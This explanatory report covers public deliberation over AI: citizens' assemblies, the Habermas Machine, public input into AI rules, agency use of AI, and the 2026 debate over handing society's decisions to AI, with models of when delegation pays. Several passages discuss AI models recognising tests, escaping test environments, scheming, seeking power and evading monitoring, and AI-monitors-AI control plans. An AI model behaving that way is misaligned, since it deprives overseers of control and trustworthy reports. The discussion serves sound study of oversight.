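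The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent British assembly. A standing body would save the months Ireland spent setting up an assembly, and it could return to a question when AI systems changed. But its members would have to rotate, or they would gradually become specialists who no longer resembled the public.

### The Habermas Machine

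Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help people with different opinions find common ground. Tessler and colleagues, several of whom worked on it, explain the procedure:

1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
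3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the leading drafts to the group, whose members rank them.
5. The members criticise the winning statement.
6. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the criticism and holds another simulated election.
7. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the new one.

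One question takes about 15 minutes. The simulated election favours compromises. Suppose the drafts are to lower the voting age (A), to lower it for local elections only (B), and to keep it at 18 (C). Two people would rank them A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. B has the fewest first choices, but it wins because three of the five people prefer it to A and three prefer it to C.

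In the original experiments, published in 2024, just over 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The lead was modest, but the system took seconds rather than the several minutes mediators needed. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight.

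*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes the participants as a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents. But Tessler and colleagues report that they trained the system with a convenience sample of 2,110 people that included too few over 65, and that a separate, representative sample gave similar results.

Some critics object to making agreement the aim. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered towards consensus, so a system that optimises for agreement may undermine what he valued. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data and voting rule already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. When people are deciding what to delegate to AI, a clear disagreement can be more useful than a vague agreement. If a thousand residents endorse using AI "responsibly", a benefits office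 still won't know which decisions its staff should keep making.

The system also has practical limits. Participants never talk to one another, so they have little chance to build trust. The system doesn't check their factual claims. It may also predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would unintentionally reduce their influence. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* points out that some groups are much less willing than others to accept AI mediation.

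Tessler and colleagues suggest including more people by splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. At 15 minutes per stage, each question would take 45 minutes. Residents could compare the final statement with the one from their own table, which is much easier than checking a summary of 1,000 opinions. The proposal still needs testing with real groups.

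But people would still have to read, write and come back as the discussion developed. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this demand on human attention as the remaining limit and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for people. That would save participants nearly all their time, but they would no longer develop their opinions through argument. In the Collective Intelligence Project's international survey, 26.6% of respondents said they would let an AI system represent their arguments, and 9.5% said they would let one attend a meeting in their place.

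### Public input into AI companies' rules

AI companies write rules for how their models should behave, and some have asked the public to contribute. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Software grouped the voters by opinion. The researchers kept the rules that had support across the groups, removed duplicates and used the resulting "constitution" to train a small model.

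About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's version did as well as a comparison model on language and mathematics tests and showed less social bias. This was a research model, however. The rules for Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, included one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

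In a similar exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible chatbot answers. It compared their preferences with its own rules and changed some of the rules where the two differed.

Both exercises took months rather than years, largely because the companies could adopt the results without anyone else's agreement. That also made them consultations, since the companies chose the questions and the participants and decided which answers to use. The exercises asked how a model should behave, not whether a court or a welfare office should rely on it. A company that committed in advance to adopting any rule with, say, 70% support in every opinion group would give the public more power, but people who don't use its products might still object to its choice of voters.

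### Agencies that use AI for their own work

Legislators and assemblies can set general rules, but agencies have to fill in the details, which can also take years. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of an American air-quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number in it took three years and involved 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Meanwhile, American agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI and class 445 of them as high-impact.

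Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues that agencies have long needed expertise to deal with complex problems, but the more expert they become, the harder it is for courts, Congress and the public to understand their decisions. Overseers therefore check whether an agency followed the right procedure, and agencies respond by producing longer records. AI might ease this trade-off by making those records easier to search and explain, for example by showing a judge which assumptions a pollution estimate depends on.

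How much AI should do depends, in Caputo's account, on the kind of decision:

| Kind of decision | Example | Role for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases under fixed criteria | Benefit claims | Match facts to criteria, flag unusual cases and explain results |
| Technical rules with a large scientific record | Air-quality standards | Summarise and model the evidence for experts to judge |
| Conflicts between values | Privacy against security | Set out the options and who would gain or lose, but leave the choice to democratic institutions |

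Caputo warns that letting AI settle a conflict between values risks "values laundering", in which a political choice looks like a neutral calculation. For AI's other uses, he proposes that agencies keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions. An agency would have to hold a new public process when a change to the model effectively changed the rule the model applies. Courts would defer to an agency only if it had audited the system properly.

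In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) answers an essay in which Caputo made a similar case. Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, thinks the main constraint on government is incentives rather than information. The reasons an agency publishes may not be the reasons it acted on. If officials have already chosen a policy, AI will help them write a more convincing justification for it.

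By making public comments easier to write, AI may also make them less useful. American agencies must consider significant comments on proposed rules, and almost all of the 52 programme offices in a government survey reported that comments had led to some substantive changes. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work, which suggested that the sender had something at stake and knew the subject. Suppose 900 informed people and 100 uninformed ones comment when writing takes effort. If AI removes most of that effort and 20,000 uninformed people comment, the informed share falls from 90% to about 4%. An official who reads 500 comments at random would find about 22 informed ones. Fraud adds to the problem. Broughel cites an investigation which found that even before modern chatbots, nearly 18 million of 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated.

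Caputo accepts that agencies might use AI for "scrutability theater" and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he argues that AI could also change agencies' incentives, because courts, Congress and the public could use it to examine agency decisions directly. An official is less likely to publish a weak argument if any citizen can quickly use AI to find its flaws.

That reply works where a better reading of the record would expose the problem and someone has the power to act on it. In the Robodebt case, officials kept using income averaging even though the department already had legal advice and tribunal rulings against it. Better tools for reading documents would have helped journalists and claimants, but the officials knew enough to stop. Broughel's argument is therefore stronger wherever overseers are weak. Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government*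 (2025) calls for independent inspectors with legal backing, and notes that the Trump administration had fired agencies' inspectors general while it expanded the government's use of AI.

An agency could show which of them is right by recording predictions. If the air-quality regulator forecast how much pollution and illness a rule would prevent, an outside body could compare the forecast with the results five years later. Forecasts and results should both improve if the agency is making better decisions, but not if it is only writing longer and better justifications for them.

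### When the briefing comes from an AI system

AI could also help people deliberate by explaining the subject. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 77.2% said that a personal AI-generated report on what a local decision would mean for their household would make them more likely to get involved. But only 20% of Americans say it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). If people rely on AI briefings they can't check when deciding what AI systems may do, they may have delegated that judgement to AI before they vote.

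People have always depended on newspapers, officials and experts, who can mislead them too. The danger is greater with AI if everyone depends on the same few models. If each of an assembly's 99 members would reach the right answer 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. If they all instead followed one AI briefing that is right 90% of the time, each member would do much better, but the majority would be right only 90% of the time, because the members would all be wrong together and their errors could no longer cancel out.

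Real members' errors are never fully independent, and there may be no right answer to a question about values. Still, the example shows why several briefings are better than one. If three independent systems were each right 90% of the time and each briefed a different third of the members, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. The gain would be smaller in practice because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

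Some evidence suggests that AI can sway people's opinions without their noticing. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Those who used the assistant were more likely to argue for that side, and their own opinions moved towards it in a later survey. Most did not notice the assistant's bias. Tessler and colleagues report a more reassuring result for the Habermas Machine, with no statistical relationship between bias in its statements and changes in participants' beliefs. But that system was designed to represent the participants' own opinions, whereas a briefing introduces new claims.

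An assembly can test for this influence. Members could write down their opinions before they see any AI material, and organisers could then give half of them AI briefings and the other half briefings by human experts who disagree. If the two halves reached very different conclusions, the briefings would be the likely cause. With about 50 people in each half, though, the margin of error on the difference would be around 20 percentage points, so the test would miss a moderate bias. Several assemblies using the same design could together detect a smaller bias.

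Someone other than the agency that hopes to delegate or the company that hopes to sell to it should also choose the AI system and its instructions. An independent secretariat could do this, publish the instructions and let each side of the debate question the system in public. Tessler and colleagues suggest a similar check on mediation, letting participants see the system's predictions of their preferences and correct the wrong ones.

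Even with these checks, the public still has to trust somebody's account of what AI can do. It can rely less on such accounts by starting with delegations that are small, easy to check and easy to reverse. If a benefits office lets an AI system calculate incomes for a year, staff can count how many claimants won their appeals and how many errors turned up in the cases they sampled, without the system's help. An assembly can look at those counts before it considers anything larger.

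## Whether and when to hand over the largest decisions

The largest delegation anyone has proposed is handover, which means transferring decisions about society's overall direction to AI systems. Handover may not count as delegation, because an institution that delegates remains answerable for the result and can take the decision back, while a society that had handed over completely could do neither. In November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies publicly disagreed about handover.

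The word "handoverism" covers both the belief that humanity will hand its largest decisions to AI and the belief that it should. Many people hold only the first belief. The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He expects an AI to rule humanity because he sees no other outcome once superintelligence exists, and he hopes it will rule benevolently. He would prefer a different outcome, but his greatest fear is that everyone might die.

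It is unclear how many people in the field want a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports one, and says she thinks the view is even more common inside the AI companies. The estimate comes from one observer, who had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she wrote her essay.

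### The case for a deliberate handover

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended handover in *Against Against Handover* (2026). He describes five versions, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Going by the names, these would leave people with very different amounts of control. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone, so an AI that did only this would still let people decide most things.

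In the "God" version, people become convinced that an immensely capable AI is fully aligned, then ask it to arrange the world however it likes. Alexander writes that he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", and Teslo reads him as favouring this version. If the AI understands what is good for people and wants it, the argument is hard to resist. If it is also the better judge, most instructions that change what it would have done will make the outcome worse.

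According to Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, other supporters draw an analogy with self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive less or not at all. Likewise, they say, if an AI system can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control would be irrational or even unethical.

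The comparison with self-driving cars is weak on the most important points. A regulator can count crashes per million miles, everyone agrees that crashes are bad, and a city can take a dangerous model off the road. But there is only one human society to test a handover on, and its members disagree about what success would look like. Alexander's argument therefore depends heavily on people satisfying themselves that the AI is aligned, and someone would have to decide which people need to be satisfied. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI is aligned, which is getting harder as models learn to recognise tests.

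Teslo found few concrete accounts of how a handover would work. She considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete. Any such plan has to specify who must agree, what evidence is enough and whether people can change their minds later, and a one-line request to a godlike AI would specify none of these.

Parekh would rather have billions of AI systems working for eight billion people than one or two systems running everything. This would avoid a single ruler, but systems built on a few similar models can fail together. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people might lose their influence through gradual disempowerment, without any AI ruling them.

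### Consent and self-determination

Teslo's main objection is that people would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation, even if the AI were benevolent and they lived comfortably. She asks what democracy would mean in such a civilisation, and at what point most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also doubts that people would remain useful to one another. She distinguishes this scenario from the rarer view that human extinction would be acceptable if something better replaced us.

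People resist delegation partly because they don't want to lose the experience of doing things themselves. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes a friend who asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, a game he had never run, and had a world record within a couple of days. Zhou felt the same way about this as about Alexander's request to a godlike AI. But a voter can't recover self-government alone, the way someone who misses playing the game can still play it.

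Politicians have begun to take up the objection. Maryland Governor Wes Moore, a possible 2028 presidential candidate, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

A supporter of handover can reply that most people never consented to society's present direction either, and that delay also harms people without their consent. About 60 million people die each year. If an AI in charge could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million preventable deaths. Whether preventing them requires a handover depends on the obstacle. If it is a lack of medical knowledge, people can let AI systems design drugs without letting them govern. If it is war or bad government, the AI would need some political authority to remove it.

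A society could also ask for consent in a referendum. Even a large majority would then be deciding for the minority, and for later generations who could not reverse the vote. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because doing so destroys the freedom that justified the choice. The same reasoning counts against an irrevocable handover, but much less against one that voters had to renew every five years, as long as they could still judge it without relying entirely on the AI's advice.

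### Whether people have any alternative

Dean Ball, who defended reactive government before he became OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has argued against the belief that handover is inevitable. He calls this belief "the silent consensus", also the title of his essay on OpenAI's website. In an October lecture, he said that people in the industry share an intuition that machines will take over the direction of society, but don't agree that this would be good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He speaks for himself here, and his team's blog gives its authors' views, not OpenAI's positions (Ball, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, 2026).

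Ball argues that such predictions have so far been too dramatic. He thinks that if someone who held this belief five or ten years ago had learned what today's systems can do, they would have expected far more unemployment and loss of human power than has occurred. This is a good reason to distrust confident timetables, but it is weaker evidence about the eventual outcome, because organisations may adopt AI slowly at first and quickly later. Employment is also an imperfect measure of power, since an official can keep her job while approving whatever the system recommends.

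Ball admits he could be wrong. He said many basic principles of liberalism might have to go if autonomous AI companies began to beat companies run by people. His optimism therefore depends on the outcome of a competition that supporters of the consensus expect people to lose.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes handover but thinks every suggested alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or too unstable to last. In his view, most AI companies and their leaders know that handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope someone will come up with a better plan. He quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who observes that the organisations most committed to AI have been the most successful, and that organisations end up giving more of themselves over to it whatever their original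 goal. If that continues, groups that keep people in charge will be outcompeted.

Mowshowitz describes an alternative from Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, in which people would use AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises Barak's post but points out that the plan needs a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce.

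The same difficulty applies to Mowshowitz's exception. Any company or country could gain by building superintelligence while the others held back, so an agreement not to build it would need inspections that don't yet exist. He knows of no other stable plan, but one may still be possible. Despite intense rivalry, states have let only humans make nuclear launch decisions for decades, because they could survive a delay.

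A country could keep making its largest decisions itself only if it could survive a similar delay while its rivals defer to superintelligent systems. If AI-run defences could protect it while its people still chose its laws and leaders, competition would force it to delegate defence but not its overall direction. If slow political decisions left it too poor or too weak to protect itself, Mowshowitz would be right.

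### What company leaders have said

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Axios attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

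Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his reply at length, along with Axios's statement that it stands by its report. The table separates what each leader has said from what others attribute to them.

| Person | Own words | What others attribute to them |
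|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" | Unnamed sources describe a consensus among some of his staff that people should often hand over authority (Mills) |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | A gradual handover is a "terrible idea" | A commentator reads some of his recent remarks as jabs at Amodei (Mowshowitz) |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" | – |
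| Jan Leike, Anthropic | – | He disavows the "silent consensus" (Mowshowitz) |
| Boaz Barak, OpenAI | – | People should keep control of AI, using AI to monitor it (Mowshowitz) |

Amodei opposes letting AI govern society, but he thinks more autonomy is often clearly desirable for particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He would consider slowing or stopping some uses of AI to protect jobs, or to limit its ability to build more powerful AI by itself.

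*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that his reply did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, several of which Axios had listed. In February 2026 he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to people.

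Most of these remarks concern particular tasks, so they fit the distinction in his reply. He has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions than AI would. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. This remark is the hardest to fit with the distinction, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he presented this as one possible future, and added that the AI systems' judgement could derive from human values.

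Axios also cited an old Anthropic slide, revealed in litigation, that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". One slide is weak evidence of what a company wants years later. Mowshowitz finds Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements. Williams does not believe the reply, and argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Those leaders' statements are better evidence of the company's views than of Amodei's.

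A bigger problem for Amodei is that delegating many separate tasks can amount to handing over government. A finance ministry could let AI systems forecast revenue, draft the budget and model its effects, each as a separate task, until ministers had little left to decide. Delegating software development raises a similar problem, because it includes the software for the next AI system. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September. This doesn't mean Claude chooses what to build, but Amodei's distinction holds inside his own company only if people there keep making that choice.

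Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed. The accusation has some merit in the case of OpenAI, which is working towards an automated AI researcher while its chief executive calls for people to keep their agency. But Anthropic sells much the same kind of product, and it had become a public company only the week before.

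Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, makes the more basic criticism that a democratic process for a technology this important would start by asking whether to build it, and that nobody has asked the public. Lovely also collects Amodei's statements about timing. In February Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, though not yet, because legislation is too slow. In September he told CBS that some joint oversight by democratic governments might be the right direction, but would take years. But he has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If all of this is correct, the oversight he describes will come after the systems it is meant to oversee.

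Lovely is less convincing when he asserts that no public would vote for such a technology. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but that doesn't mean they want none of it. Elected governments have so far allowed companies to build advanced AI, and democracies have rarely held a vote before somebody invented something. That was acceptable because voters could restrict the invention later, but they might lose that option after a handover.

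### Errors of timing

Even people who would accept some kind of handoff disagree about when it should happen. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect leaders to hand off trust too early and decisions too late. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a possible "worst of both worlds" period in which AI systems control their own data centres and have permission to improve themselves. The systems could take over the world if they tried, yet people would still insist on making decisions that the systems could make better and faster, leaving serious problems unsolved.

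The two errors can occur together because handing off decisions is much easier to see than handing off trust. An official who stops signing decisions visibly gives up authority, and the law may require her signature. Trust can be handed off without any announcement. A company might give its agents access to the network one month and put them in charge of its security a few months later, without ever deciding to trust them with its survival. A commenter on the post doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that clearly felt like handing off trust.

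Leaders can therefore keep a promise that a person will always make the important decisions while giving AI systems enough power to ignore it. Kokotajlo wants the distinction partly so that critics can challenge such plans. He and his colleagues aren't confident in their forecast. They also accept that such a period might be sensible if the AI systems were trustworthy but had different values from the people they served.

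Their prediction about trust seems better founded than their prediction that people will keep making decisions for too long. Companies already give agents access faster than they can check them, as the escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 showed. The second prediction assumes that AI systems will be better than people at decisions such as how to structure society. Experiments have found that human review can make a good system worse, but only on tasks with a right answer.

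### Conditions for deferring to AI systems

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, gave three conditions that he thinks a full decision handoff needs if it is likely to go well:

1. The AI systems are wise and competent even on open-ended tasks that are extremely hard to check, such as choosing an AI company's safety strategy.
2. They are really trying to do what people want on those tasks.
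3. They are not seeking power for their own ends, or do so only to a small degree.

Greenblatt suspects that competence and effort may be larger obstacles in practice than power-seeking, which discussions of AI risk often focus on. If a company asks an AI system which safety research to fund, the system may have poor judgement, it may have good judgement but write whatever its reviewers are likely to approve, or it may favour projects that would leave its successors unmonitored. The company could receive an equally persuasive plan in all three cases.

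Testers can look for power-seeking by giving a system an apparent chance to escape or sabotage something. To test its judgement, they need someone who knows which strategy was right, and that may not be clear for years. METR's few tests of open-ended judgement suggest that models in late 2026 did not meet the condition on competence.

Greenblatt wrote the conditions with safety work inside an AI company in mind. They leave out consent when applied to a whole society, so Teslo could object to a handover that met all three.

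Greenblatt also thinks it may be right to hand off trust to AI systems despite a serious chance that they are scheming against people, if the alternatives are worse. Kokotajlo replied that people shouldn't treat handing off trust to untrustworthy systems as reasonable merely because it will probably happen. He added that he and Greenblatt don't disagree much, since his post also allows for cases where the alternatives are worse. The decision depends on how soon waiting becomes more dangerous than handing off trust.

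### When waiting pays

A simple model shows what the best date depends on. Suppose an institution gains a benefit *b* each month once it has delegated a decision. If it delegates at month *t*, there is a probability *r*(*t*) that the delegation causes a loss *L*. The probability falls over time as the institution trains reviewers and tests the system. Another month of waiting costs *b* and reduces the expected loss by *L* times that month's fall in *r*. Waiting therefore pays as long as

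(monthly fall in *r*) × *L* > *b*

Suppose *r* starts at 10% and falls by a factor of *e*, to about 37% of its previous level, every 24 months. Then *r*(*t*) = 0.1·*e*^(−*t*/24), and its monthly fall is *r*(*t*)/24. If the loss would equal 1,000 months of benefit, the first month of waiting reduces the expected loss by about 4.2*b* and costs only *b*. The gain from waiting shrinks each month, and it equals the cost at

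*t* = 24 × ln(1,000 × 0.1/24) ≈ 34 months

By then the risk is 2.4%. The institution has given up 34*b* by waiting and still faces an expected loss of 24*b*, a total of 58*b*, compared with an expected loss of 100*b* if it had delegated immediately. But if the loss would equal only 100 months of benefit, the first month of waiting reduces the expected loss by about 0.4*b* and gives up *b*, so the best date to delegate is now, even though the risk is still 10%.

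The next table keeps *L* at 1,000*b* and changes how quickly the institution gets ready.

| Time for the risk to fall by a factor of *e* | Best month to delegate | Risk at that date | Cost of waiting plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 25 | 1.2% | 37*b* |
| 24 months | 34 | 2.4% | 58*b* |
| 48 months | 35 | 4.8% | 83*b* |
| The risk never falls | Now, or not at all | 10% | 100*b* |

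An institution that cuts its preparation time from 48 months to 24 should wait almost exactly as long as it would have otherwise, but it will face half the risk when it delegates. If readiness doesn't improve, waiting gains nothing, but delegating may still not be worthwhile. With a constant 10% risk, the expected loss equals 100 months of benefit, so delegating is worthwhile only if the institution will use the system for longer than that.

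These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate *r* for a handover of society's direction, because none has ever happened. The model is more useful for comparing decisions. A benefits office that lets an AI system calculate incomes can repay anyone it underpays, so its loss from a mistake is small compared with the benefit, and it has little reason to wait. A child protection agency has far more to lose from a mistake, so it has good reason to prepare first.

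### Decisions that people can't take back

An irreversible mistake makes *L* larger because the harm continues for as long as people can't correct it. In the example, each tenfold increase in *L* delays the best date by about 55 months. A loss of 10,000*b* moves it from month 34 to about month 90.

This assumes that the risk keeps falling towards zero. Suppose the risk could never fall below 1%, however long people tested the system. With a loss of 10,000*b*, the expected loss would always be at least 100*b*, or more than eight years of benefit. If the loss were large enough, it would be best never to hand over. A supporter of irrevocable handover therefore has to show that people can make the risk extremely small, which is much harder than showing that the AI is probably aligned. Teslo's objection concerns a further loss, that of self-determination, which people would suffer even if the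 AI worked perfectly.

Waiting also gives people a chance to learn that they shouldn't delegate at all. Suppose the choice is irrevocable and delegating would bring benefits of *b* a month for the next 120 months. A year of testing will show, with equal probability, either that the system is safe or that it has a 20% chance of causing a loss of 1,000*b*. Delegating now is worth 120*b* minus an expected loss of 100*b*, or 20*b*. If people wait a year, half the time they find that the system is safe and gain 108*b*, and half the time they refuse and gain nothing, so waiting is worth 54*b* on average. If they could withdraw the system before it did serious harm, they would have less reason to wait, because they could learn from using it.

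### What rivals change

A rival can make waiting dangerous in itself. Suppose that each month there is a chance *h* that a rival hands over to its own AI system first, with a probability *q* of a catastrophe that costs everyone *L*. Waiting now pays only while

(monthly fall in *r*) × *L* > *b* + *h* × (*q* − *r*) × *L*

In the example with a loss of 1,000*b*, suppose the rival's risk is 20%. If the rival has a 1% chance of acting each month, the best date moves from month 34 to month 13, when the risk is still 5.8%. If the chance is 3%, the best date is within the first month, when the risk is almost 10%. Greenblatt's willingness to accept a serious risk makes sense in this kind of situation.

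The extra term disappears if the rival is equally careful, because *q* then equals *r*. The pressure to hurry comes from believing the rival is more reckless. Two companies that each believed this about the other would both act early, and at least one would be wrong. Before a company uses this argument to justify a risky handoff, it should have to show, preferably to someone outside the company, why its own system is safer.

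A short lead adds little safety. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. In the example, one month of preparation would reduce the risk from 10% to 9.6%. An agreement among rivals to slow down would reduce *h* and move the best date back towards month 34, provided they used the extra time to prepare.
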